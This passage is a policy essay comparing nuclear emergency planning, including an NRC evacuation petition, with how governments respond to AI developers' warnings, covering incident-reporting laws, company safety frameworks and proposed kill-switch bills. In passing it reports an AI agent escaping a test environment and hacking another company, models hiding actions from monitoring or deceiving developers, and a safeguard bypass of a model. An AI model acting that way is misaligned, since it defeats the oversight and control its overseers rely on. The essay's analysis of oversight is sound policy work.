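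Another commenter challenged McKenna's assumption that severe consequences are improbable, counting a serious meltdown somewhere in the world every seven years on average. The NRC replied that past accidents abroad do not predict the risk at a particular US plant, which has its own design and has had safety improvements since those accidents. Neither argument settles the petition, because an official who receives a recommendation is already facing a General Emergency and needs to know how likely it is to produce a large release.

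Opponents also wanted the NRC to plan for the worst case, a core that melts through the reactor vessel and the containment. They said that no existing rule would protect people in such an accident, and that tens of thousands would die whether people sheltered or evacuated. The NRC cited its rules on emergency cooling, but cooling has already failed in the accident they described. It answered more convincingly that planners consider the whole range of accidents, including this one, and weigh how likely each is. If every plan assumed the worst case, staff would recommend large evacuations in many emergencies that never came close to it.

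Some opponents feared that the petition would weaken emergency planning and reduce what the industry owes accident victims. The NRC said that the petition would not change liability, which the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs. The act limits what each operator must pay, and Congress would decide what to do about damage above the limit. The NRC is right about the law, but fewer relocated families would probably mean fewer claims, so the industry has a financial interest in the outcome.

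### The petition for larger zones

Opponents of McKenna's petition wanted more evacuation planning, and the NRC responded by citing its 2014 refusal to enlarge the planning zones. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, had petitioned in February 2012 for larger zones, including one of about 25 miles for airborne releases, which would cover more than six times the area of the present one.

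The group's proposed text, as reprinted by the NRC (2014), would have required sirens throughout the larger zone, transport for older people, prisoners and schoolchildren, and shelters outside that zone. It would also have required regular full-scale evacuation drills. The NRC had already refused similar requests in 1990.

NIRS and McKenna drew almost opposite lessons from Fukushima, but parts of their proposals are compatible. In *Why nuclear emergency planning reform matters*, NIRS explains that it wanted every other two-yearly exercise to include a natural disaster, so that evaluators could see whether hospitals and bus companies could cope with blocked roads. Such exercises and guaranteed transport would both make evacuation less deadly. A full-scale drill over 25 miles is harder to defend, because moving large numbers of people for practice would expose them to the travel risks of a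 real evacuation without reducing their radiation dose.

### What supporters wanted, and who controls the threshold

Supporters asked for practical changes as well as new research. They wanted state radiation officials, FEMA and the companies to help develop any new strategy. They also wanted enough time to budget for it, rewrite procedures, change dose-projection software and train staff. The NRC agreed. A better-designed procedure could still work less well in an emergency if half the shift crews had not learned it.

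One supporter argued that operators should not base recommendations on worst-case dose estimates, and that even realistic estimates could lead to harmful actions because EPA sets its guides well below dangerous doses. The NRC disagreed with the second point, replying that realistic projections make unnecessary protective actions less likely. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection. If EPA's threshold is too low for nursing-home residents, an accurate projection slightly above it could still lead to an evacuation that harms them.

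Another comment proposed using 10 rem, ten times EPA's present starting point. The NRC said it had no authority to change EPA's guides, so it could grant McKenna's petition in full without changing the most important number, EPA's 1 rem starting point. The guides allow officials to depart from them, but an operator's written procedure is likely to follow the published number.

### Ten years from petition to rule

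NRC staff sent the commissioners a paper on the petition in September 2022. The agency's chair, Christopher Hanson, voted in December 2023 to start a rulemaking (*Chair Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0083*, 2023). He wrote that research since the last major update in 2011 had shown that protective actions could unintentionally harm the public. He wanted the staff to stop if they found that the benefits did not justify the costs. The commissioners' decision is dated 7 July 2025, and the NRC closed the petition later that month by moving its four issues into a new rulemaking, docket NRC-2025-0412.

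That decision commits the NRC to studying the issues, but not to adopting McKenna's wording. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (February 2026) lists the work as medium priority. The agency plans to publish the technical and legal case for a rule in January 2027, a proposed rule in September 2028 and a final rule in January 2030, almost ten years after McKenna wrote to it. Until then, operators can keep using their existing procedures. The NRC could revise its guidance sooner. That would probably help more people than adding a sentence to the regulations, because shift crews work from procedures based on the guidance.

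### The July 2026 proposal

A different rulemaking is moving much faster. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing in response to an executive order from President Trump. The proposal would open the performance-based planning framework to every reactor.

The NRC created that framework in *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023). Under it, instead of following the full list of planning standards, an operator demonstrates that it can perform the necessary emergency functions. The planning zone covers the area where people could receive more than 1 rem over four days and where prompt, pre-planned protective actions are necessary. The calculation accounts for how likely each accident is, how much radioactive material it would release and how quickly.

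Smaller and slower releases like those SOARCA found would tend to shrink such a zone. At a large plant, the zone might still extend well beyond the site boundary, and the plant would still need offsite plans and FEMA's review of them. A plant whose zone ended at the site boundary would need neither, and the state and county would have to rely on general plans written for floods, fires and chemical spills.

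The NRC says its proposal aims to speed up licensing, give new technologies more certainty and reduce detailed requirements that matter little for safety. It also says the changes would strengthen the use of risk in planning. The proposal would let companies build reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. Together, these changes could put more people near a reactor while requiring less preparation outside it. That may be reasonable for a small reactor that cannot release much radioactive material, but that judgment depends almost entirely on the accident calculations being right.

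Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to an earlier NRC proposal that would have let new reactors operate without offsite emergency plans. He argued that past disasters show that a workable plan is the key to limiting suffering and deaths, Common Dreams reported. The deaths of hospital patients at Fukushima support this argument.

McKenna's petition therefore gives little support for removing offsite plans, even though it relies on the same accident research. If evacuation is dangerous, communities need to prepare better for deciding who should stay and how to care for them. A county without a plan can still evacuate in a panic, and its nursing home residents would probably suffer most.

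In its February schedule, the NRC expected to publish the final licensing rule on 23 November 2026. The proposal came out more than two months behind that schedule, and in August the staff were still holding public meetings to explain it. Even with further delays, the NRC will probably decide how much land needs a dedicated emergency plan years before it finishes the rule on whether the actions in those plans do more good than harm.

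## What follows today when an AI developer raises an alarm

A US nuclear operator normally tells the state about a General Emergency within 15 minutes, and officials then choose from protective actions planned years earlier. In California, an AI developer usually has 15 days to report a serious incident involving one of its most capable models. The state office that receives the report must review it, but the law doesn't specify what should happen next.

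New York and the European Union set shorter deadlines for some incidents, but they also do not specify what the response should be. Developers' own safety frameworks are more specific about what follows a warning sign, but they mostly cover what the company will do. In December 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Governments had prepared part of their response in advance and, it seems, improvised the rest.

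### What California asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with an enormous amount of computing power. Under its reporting provision, reprinted by CounselStack, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

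The law counts four things as critical safety incidents, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises:

- Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
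- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

In the first three cases, harm has already happened. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report it as a critical safety incident until someone got hurt. Nuclear staff can declare a General Emergency before any radioactive material escapes. The rule on deceptive models comes closest to this because it doesn't require an injury. But the developer has to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and the law has no equivalent of the preset readings that determine which emergency class a reactor crew declares.

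A report to California must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to recommend what the state should do, whereas a nuclear plant operator must make a recommendation when it declares a General Emergency.

Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass these reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting provision does not require Cal OES to warn anyone or give it the power to make a company stop using a model.

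Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model it uses internally has been hiding its actions from monitoring software, and decides that this materially increases catastrophic risk. Unless someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer has until 16 March to report it to Cal OES. Cal OES could then legally forward the report to the governor the same day, or read it and file it without taking further action.

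This is defensible, because the law is meant to collect information that governments didn't have, and legislators in 2025 would have struggled to write a sensible response to incidents nobody had seen yet. Companies may also report more candidly if their reports stay confidential. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal for submitting them confidentially. The public will get an anonymised annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These summaries may help legislators improve the law, but they will come far too late for anyone to act on a particular warning.

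Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could reveal a danger before it causes harm, although a problem found just after one summary might not appear until the next. Breaking the law can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

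Cal OES also coordinates planning for an accident at Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant. If the plant declared a General Emergency, the office would already have maps, evacuation routes and rehearsed messages.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Her office said that large developers would have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and publish annual reports.

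The 72 hours start only once the company has recognised the incident. A reactor crew also has a time limit for recognising an emergency, but a developer could reasonably take weeks to investigate a model's odd behaviour.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, they promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on what happened:

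- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm, for instance to people's health or to property.

The rule on stolen weights fills the gap in California's definition because it applies even if nobody has been injured. The deadlines handle urgency less well than California's 24-hour rule does. They depend on the type of harm, so a company could have longer to report a death that is likely to be followed by another tomorrow than a power failure that is already over.

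The Commission has the strongest powers of the three recipients. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine a company that refuses. These powers were due to take effect in August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Of anything in the three systems, this alert comes closest to an official alarm, but the Commission does not have to act on it.

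| Law or code | What developers report | To whom | How fast | What the recipient must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Cal OES, or the police or another authority if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent risk; summaries about every three months | Cal OES must review incident reports and may pass them on |
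| RAISE Act, New York, due to start in January 2027 | Safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office publishes annual reports; the law sets no particular response to an incident |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including major security breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | The Commission may investigate and may ask for a model's restriction or withdrawal |

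### What the companies have promised

The developers' safety frameworks look more like a nuclear operator's emergency scheme. Each one describes dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do if its tests suggest that a model has any of them. The companies have revised these frameworks several times, so details may differ between versions.

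| Company and framework | What crossing a threshold commits the company to do | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Assess the danger in regular risk reports, and apply the safeguards it has said it will adopt regardless of its competitors | No set action; it recommends measures for the whole industry, some of which would probably need government help |
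| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | At "High" capability, have sufficient safeguards before release; at "Critical", have them during development too, and halt until it has specified them | No set action |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Review before release whether safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level | No set action; it aims to inform authorities if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

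Google DeepMind's aim to inform the authorities is the closest of these to a nuclear operator's notification. But the aim has no deadline and applies only when the company believes it hasn't brought a serious risk under control.

Anthropic's policy shows why promises by a single company are hard to keep. Earlier versions said the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that as a general promise, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument has some force, but the company's response to its own alarm now depends partly on what its competitors do. A nuclear operator doesn't face this problem, because it has no reason to ignore a failing pump just because a nearby reactor keeps running.

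SB 53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks and comply with them, and a developer that breaks its own framework could be fined. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A US nuclear operator, by contrast, needs the NRC's approval before any change that would make its emergency plan less effective.

### A warning that began in private

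On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

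The AI companies told the US government first. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets, and CAISI is a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

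The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check this. It's also unclear whether the summer talks were about these weaknesses or the general pace of progress.

None of the reporting rules clearly required the companies to tell anyone. Nobody had been hurt, no model had been stolen, and neither company has described a loss of control, so the discoveries don't seem to fit California's definition of a critical safety incident. They might have belonged in a summary to Cal OES if a company had assessed them as a catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU code's incident reports cover harm and security breaches, not mathematical results.

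The companies therefore seem to have raised the alarm voluntarily. Both had signed agreements in August 2024 to let CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test new models, which gave them somewhere to take it. But the joint statement doesn't cite those agreements, a law or either company's safety framework as the reason for reporting.

### The request to stop

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request was made weeks earlier, and neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it.

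Reports differ on whether all the labs complied. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that this was unclear, but Reuters reported the same day that all three had paused. Its unnamed sources said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). The Information had reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused.

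Several news organisations reported the request separately, so it very probably happened, but the dates are less certain. If Anthropic did stop in October because of the NSA, the agency was worried enough to interrupt the research at least a month before it warned the public.

A state could not justify that sort of delay after a General Emergency, but secrecy is easier to justify here. Warning people about a radioactive plume doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas telling them that a type of encryption has a weakness may help attackers find it, even without the details, because they learn where to look. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the labs' work.

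Delaying a warning also does harm, because replacing encryption across an organisation can take years. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and each month without a warning gives them time to collect more. Officials could have urged everyone to upgrade faster without explaining why, but people would have had less reason to listen.

The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but it doesn't mention a pause. The citation reads like a polite objection to what the NSA reportedly wanted, though the companies may have gone along with it.

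### Two warnings on the same day

The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) issued the public warning in a joint statement on Wednesday 2 December. They said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They assessed that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

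The NSA also published a notice calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new standards, which rely on different mathematics.

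Both messages can be true. A weakness may matter a great deal for military secrets that must be kept for decades, yet pose little danger to anyone's bank account this month. But the agencies left readers to work that out. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) said in its headline description that the government saw no immediate threat and "its own NSA disagrees". Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly.

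The timing made it worse, because two days earlier Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. It had first shared the work with outside cryptographers and the US government. The research was unrelated to the secret discoveries, but when the NSA's warning appeared, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the agency was referring to the published research.

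The British government clarified that point before the American one did. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research. He said the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

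Late that afternoon, NIST (2026), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, also made a statement. It said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to speed up their transition. But Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no affected algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. He added that NIST hadn't linked to the statement from its home page or news pages.

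Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, was also worried about where information was coming from. The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had become the most useful source of technical information. The outside experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, so other people guessed which algorithms were affected.

The companies finally identified themselves as the source on Saturday 5 December. The White House shared their statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the administration's AI task force. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that bank accounts were not being drained and that people didn't need to hoard food (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

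### What people could do with the warning

Judged by the research on public warnings behind the NRC's guidance, the December messages gave a clear instruction, "move to the new standards", to anyone who runs a computer network. They described the hazard poorly, though that may have been unavoidable. They could have said much more plainly on the first day that ordinary people didn't need to do anything.

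Some investors acted anyway. Caputo and colleagues reported that cryptocurrencies had plunged and cybersecurity shares had soared as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and nobody had told its owners whether that cryptography was affected. They were much like residents just outside an evacuation zone who hear sirens but get no instructions.

The deadlines also varied a lot:

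- The NSA told operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up immediately.
- Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner.
- An executive order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 overall. Their most important systems had to switch by 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures.
- Britain kept its existing date of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

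Some of this variation makes sense, because a military network has more to lose than a local council and an AI company can replace its software faster than a government department can. Still, a bank reading all four would have struggled to tell how much difference the discoveries made. Whitehouse answered that the existing deadlines had never been optional. Soghoian worried instead that a panicked upgrade could knock out important systems.

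### Which steps had a plan behind them

The protective action was ready before the warning because governments had been preparing for years to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, the June order set deadlines, and the NSA already had a 1 January deadline for national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Officials facing a new kind of danger could therefore recommend something engineers already knew how to do. They were lucky that a plan made for quantum computers also worked for a discovery by AI.

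Much less is public about how officials got from the companies' warning to that action.

| Step | When | Evidence of a plan made beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The labs tell the US government | Private talks from the summer; exact dates withheld | Testing agreements existed, but the labs don't say that they followed them |
| The NSA asks for a pause | Weeks before 3 December, and perhaps by October | None published |
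| The US tells Britain | By 3 December | Classified channels existed; no public rule for AI discoveries |
| The NSA tells sensitive networks to speed up | 2 December | Yes for the action and earlier deadlines; none published for the trigger |
| The labs restrict access, tighten security and add safeguards | Announced 5 December | Their frameworks provide for safeguards, but the joint statement cites no threshold |
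| The labs and the government explain the danger to the public | 2 to 5 December | They consulted each other, but no published procedure |

VandeHei reports that, despite the consultation, the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including both labs, backed the government's call in a joint statement the same day. So the companies had at least some notice, even if the NSA chose the date.

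The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general) is not a plan for responding to an AI developer's alarm. It is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Clayton cited it in his statement for the companies' general promise to act responsibly.

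The other is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which US officials use to decide whether to reveal security flaws the government has found. Soghoian thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It also fits this case poorly because companies found the flaws and brought them to the government.

The NSA may have had an unpublished plan. VandeHei describes something like a secret regulatory regime, in which the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, officials may have been following a procedure when they asked for the pause. But outsiders couldn't tell whether they followed it well, and there are no public exercise reports like FEMA's to show whether the procedure works.

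Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering rules that would give it a first look at significant code-breaking discoveries made with AI. This suggests that the agency had no formal right to see them and was probably relying on the companies to report them voluntarily.

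## What a pre-agreed link between AI alert levels and government action would need

US officials had an action ready for the 2026 encryption warning, but no published plan set out how the warning would lead to that action. Nuclear planners have worked on the steps between warning and action since 1979, with mixed results.

| | Usual US arrangement | Shoreham under the company's plan | Fukushima in 2011 | Japan now | AI warning of December 2026 |
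|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The operator | The operator | The prime minister, after the operator's report | The prime minister, from the regulator's draft | Two developers told the government privately |
| Who orders | A governor or another state or local official | A company employee, unless officials stepped in | The prime minister's office and, once, the governor | The prime minister, through governors and mayors | No order to the public; the NSA reportedly asked the labs to pause research |
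| What is fixed in advance | Triggers, recommendation procedure, broadcasts, routes | A company plan that the county and state rejected | A 10 km planning zone and a forecasting system | Evacuation to 5 km, sheltering to 30 km, dose-rate triggers | New encryption standards and deadlines |
| What is left to judgment | Whether to order what the operator recommends | Whether officials would follow the plan | How far to evacuate and how long to shelter | Evacuation farther out; how long sheltering lasts | Whom to warn, when, and whether research should stop |
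| Who tests it | FEMA, every two years | FEMA, with federal staff playing the missing officials | The authorities, in their own drills | No regulator approves the evacuation plans; courts have reviewed some | No public exercises |
| How it ends | State and local officials lift protective actions | The company would have decided | Sheltering ran for over five weeks with no set limit | Officials review sheltering daily from the third day | No published rule |
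| How it failed or who contested it | McKenna argued that evacuation can kill more people than radiation; neighbouring states differ on potassium iodide | A trial court found that the company had no power to run an evacuation | Data links failed and hospital patients died | An earthquake blocked roads and destroyed houses near another plant | Agencies gave conflicting impressions of the danger |

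In June 2026 the Commerce Department also imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls by the end of the month after a review. A planning meeting beforehand would probably have revealed that an order aimed at some users would cut off all of them.

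Together, the cases suggest eight requirements for a link between AI alert levels and government action:

1. a named official who receives the declaration;
2. legal authority that already exists;
3. a short menu of actions with known completion times;
4. a default action that needs no consultation;
5. agreement with the people who must act;
6. exercises marked by an outsider with power over the company's licence;
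7. a rule for standing down;
8. an estimate of the harm that the action itself does.

### Someone to call, and the power to act

A reactor crew in Pennsylvania knows which state agency to call. An AI developer with an urgent warning could call Cal OES, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NSA or the White House, and each might assume that another was handling it. One official, with deputies for nights and weekends, should receive every declaration and acknowledge it within minutes. That official could suppress a warning, so the developer should send a copy to a second agency.

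The official then needs legal authority to take the likely actions. In 2011 Fukushima's governor told people to evacuate without specific legal authority, and they did. An AI company with lawyers to advise it would probably be less willing to comply without a legal basis.

Officials who lack a suitable power tend to use whichever one they have. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so in June Commerce issued what amounted to a nationality test, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The NSA reportedly requested a pause, but a company can refuse a request, and if it complies, outsiders have no order to challenge in court. The events of 2026 support the conclusion of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) that the administration's AI Action Plan left "open questions around implementation and authorities".

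### Actions with known completion times

The closest AI equivalent of an evacuation time estimate would be an estimate of how long a company needs to stop every running copy of a model or move its customers to an earlier version. If stopping takes ten minutes and the harm would take a day to develop, officials can check the facts first. If moving hospitals to another system takes two days, officials should either start early or leave the hospitals connected.

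Nuclear planners leave the slowest 10 percent of evacuees out of their time estimates. Doing the same with AI customers would be riskier, because the slowest to switch models may be the most important. A chatbot user can switch to an older model in seconds, while a power company may need engineers to test the replacement. A plan should estimate switching times for customers like the power company separately.

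The menu also needs actions that do not target the AI model. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for incidents in which an AI system operates outside human control. It distinguishes response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) from resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that such a system can do less damage). The December warning required resilience, because shutting down the models that found the encryption weaknesses would have left the weaknesses in place.

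The first step in an AI plan should follow from the declaration alone, as a reactor crew's recommendation does. It should be reversible within an hour or so, for instance by letting a paused model resume its work. Withdrawing a service from the public can wait for an official's decision, as an evacuation does.

### Agreement and practice

The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant could write an emergency plan for Suffolk County, but it could not make the county's police practise it. An AI developer also depends on other organisations. Its model may run on a cloud company's computers, and only that company's staff may be able to confirm that a copy has stopped running. The developer's customers know which of their services would fail without the model. Officials should work out these details with the cloud companies and customers while writing the plan, as US nuclear plant operators do with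 counties.

No party should be able to block the arrangement by refusing to agree to it. If a cloud company refused to take part, officials should be able to set a default for it, much as a nuclear operator can when a county declines to help with its procedure.

Agreements also need testing. Reviewers found that Pennsylvania's plans, which had looked complete, relied on bus companies that no longer existed. The Future Society's (2026) report on an international meeting about serious AI incidents included the finding "Response capacity exists on paper only".

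Researchers have rehearsed part of an AI response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a US response to an AI crisis that the researchers called the Robot Insurgency. The exercise is useful practice for the people who would advise a president, but a pre-agreed link also depends on whether a duty officer answers at three in the morning and whether a cloud company can find the right machines.

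The evaluator should be able to impose consequences. FEMA can rely on the NRC's power over licences, but US law does not require an AI developer to hold a licence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed, would come closest to such a requirement. Large developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress allowed it, the department could then make a successful emergency exercise part of the evaluation.

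### Ending the action and estimating its harm

A restriction without an end date can outlast the danger. Around Fukushima, people told to shelter were still formally under that order after their shops had closed and many of them had left. An order restricting an AI company should therefore expire unless an official renews it and gives reasons. The company should not be able to end the order alone, because it loses money every hour the order lasts, but it should be able to present evidence that the danger is over.

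McKenna's complaint about evacuations applies to AI too. Switching off a model that doctors, programmers and emergency services use could hurt people even if the alarm were correct. Planners should estimate that harm before an emergency, when they have time to ask customers what would break. They should then compare it with the estimated harm of doing nothing.

### What researchers and legislators have proposed

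In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues suggested that the federal government write plans for particular AI threats, drawing on its experience with terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. They also noted that officials might need to halt a dangerous system quickly, and called for research into what this would require, such as knowing where the major data centres are and being able to shut one down. That research would help fill in the menu and the completion times.

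Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommended, among other things, that governments and developers foster robust safety cultures. Safety culture matters most for the declaration, because an engineer who expects blame for a false alarm will wait for more evidence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, treated loss of control as a matter of degree, which fits a scale of alert levels better than a single alarm.

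Three legislative proposals from 2026 would go further by creating new government powers. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to Trahan's summary (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

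According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The FRONTIER Act would provide a named official, legal authority and a rule for standing down. It would also cover internal use, which is especially valuable because a model can be dangerous before its release. But the Commerce secretary would still have to assess each case before acting, much like a governor who receives a recommendation. The power would become part of a pre-agreed link only if the department also decided which kinds of declaration would normally lead to which kinds of order.

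US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a different power in the same month, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Their House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

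The bill has the best set of response options of the three. It would require Homeland Security to consider graduated measures for companies, starting with slowing a model down or disabling one capability and including a switch to a backup system or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is part of estimating the harm it might cause. A company would have to carry out an order "as soon as practicable", so nobody would know the completion time in advance.

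The order could come before anyone was hurt, because the incidents that would allow it include a model hiding its actions from monitoring software. But those incidents exclude anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agent was in an internal evaluation when it broke out, so lawyers could argue over whether the bill covered the incident that preceded the breakout. It is also unclear how the bill would treat an unreleased model, because the bill defines the companies it covers partly by whether they make the technology available to others. The agent that hacked Hugging Face used one unreleased model.

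A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and does not require exercises.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court before blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), blocking a model would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have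 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the department.

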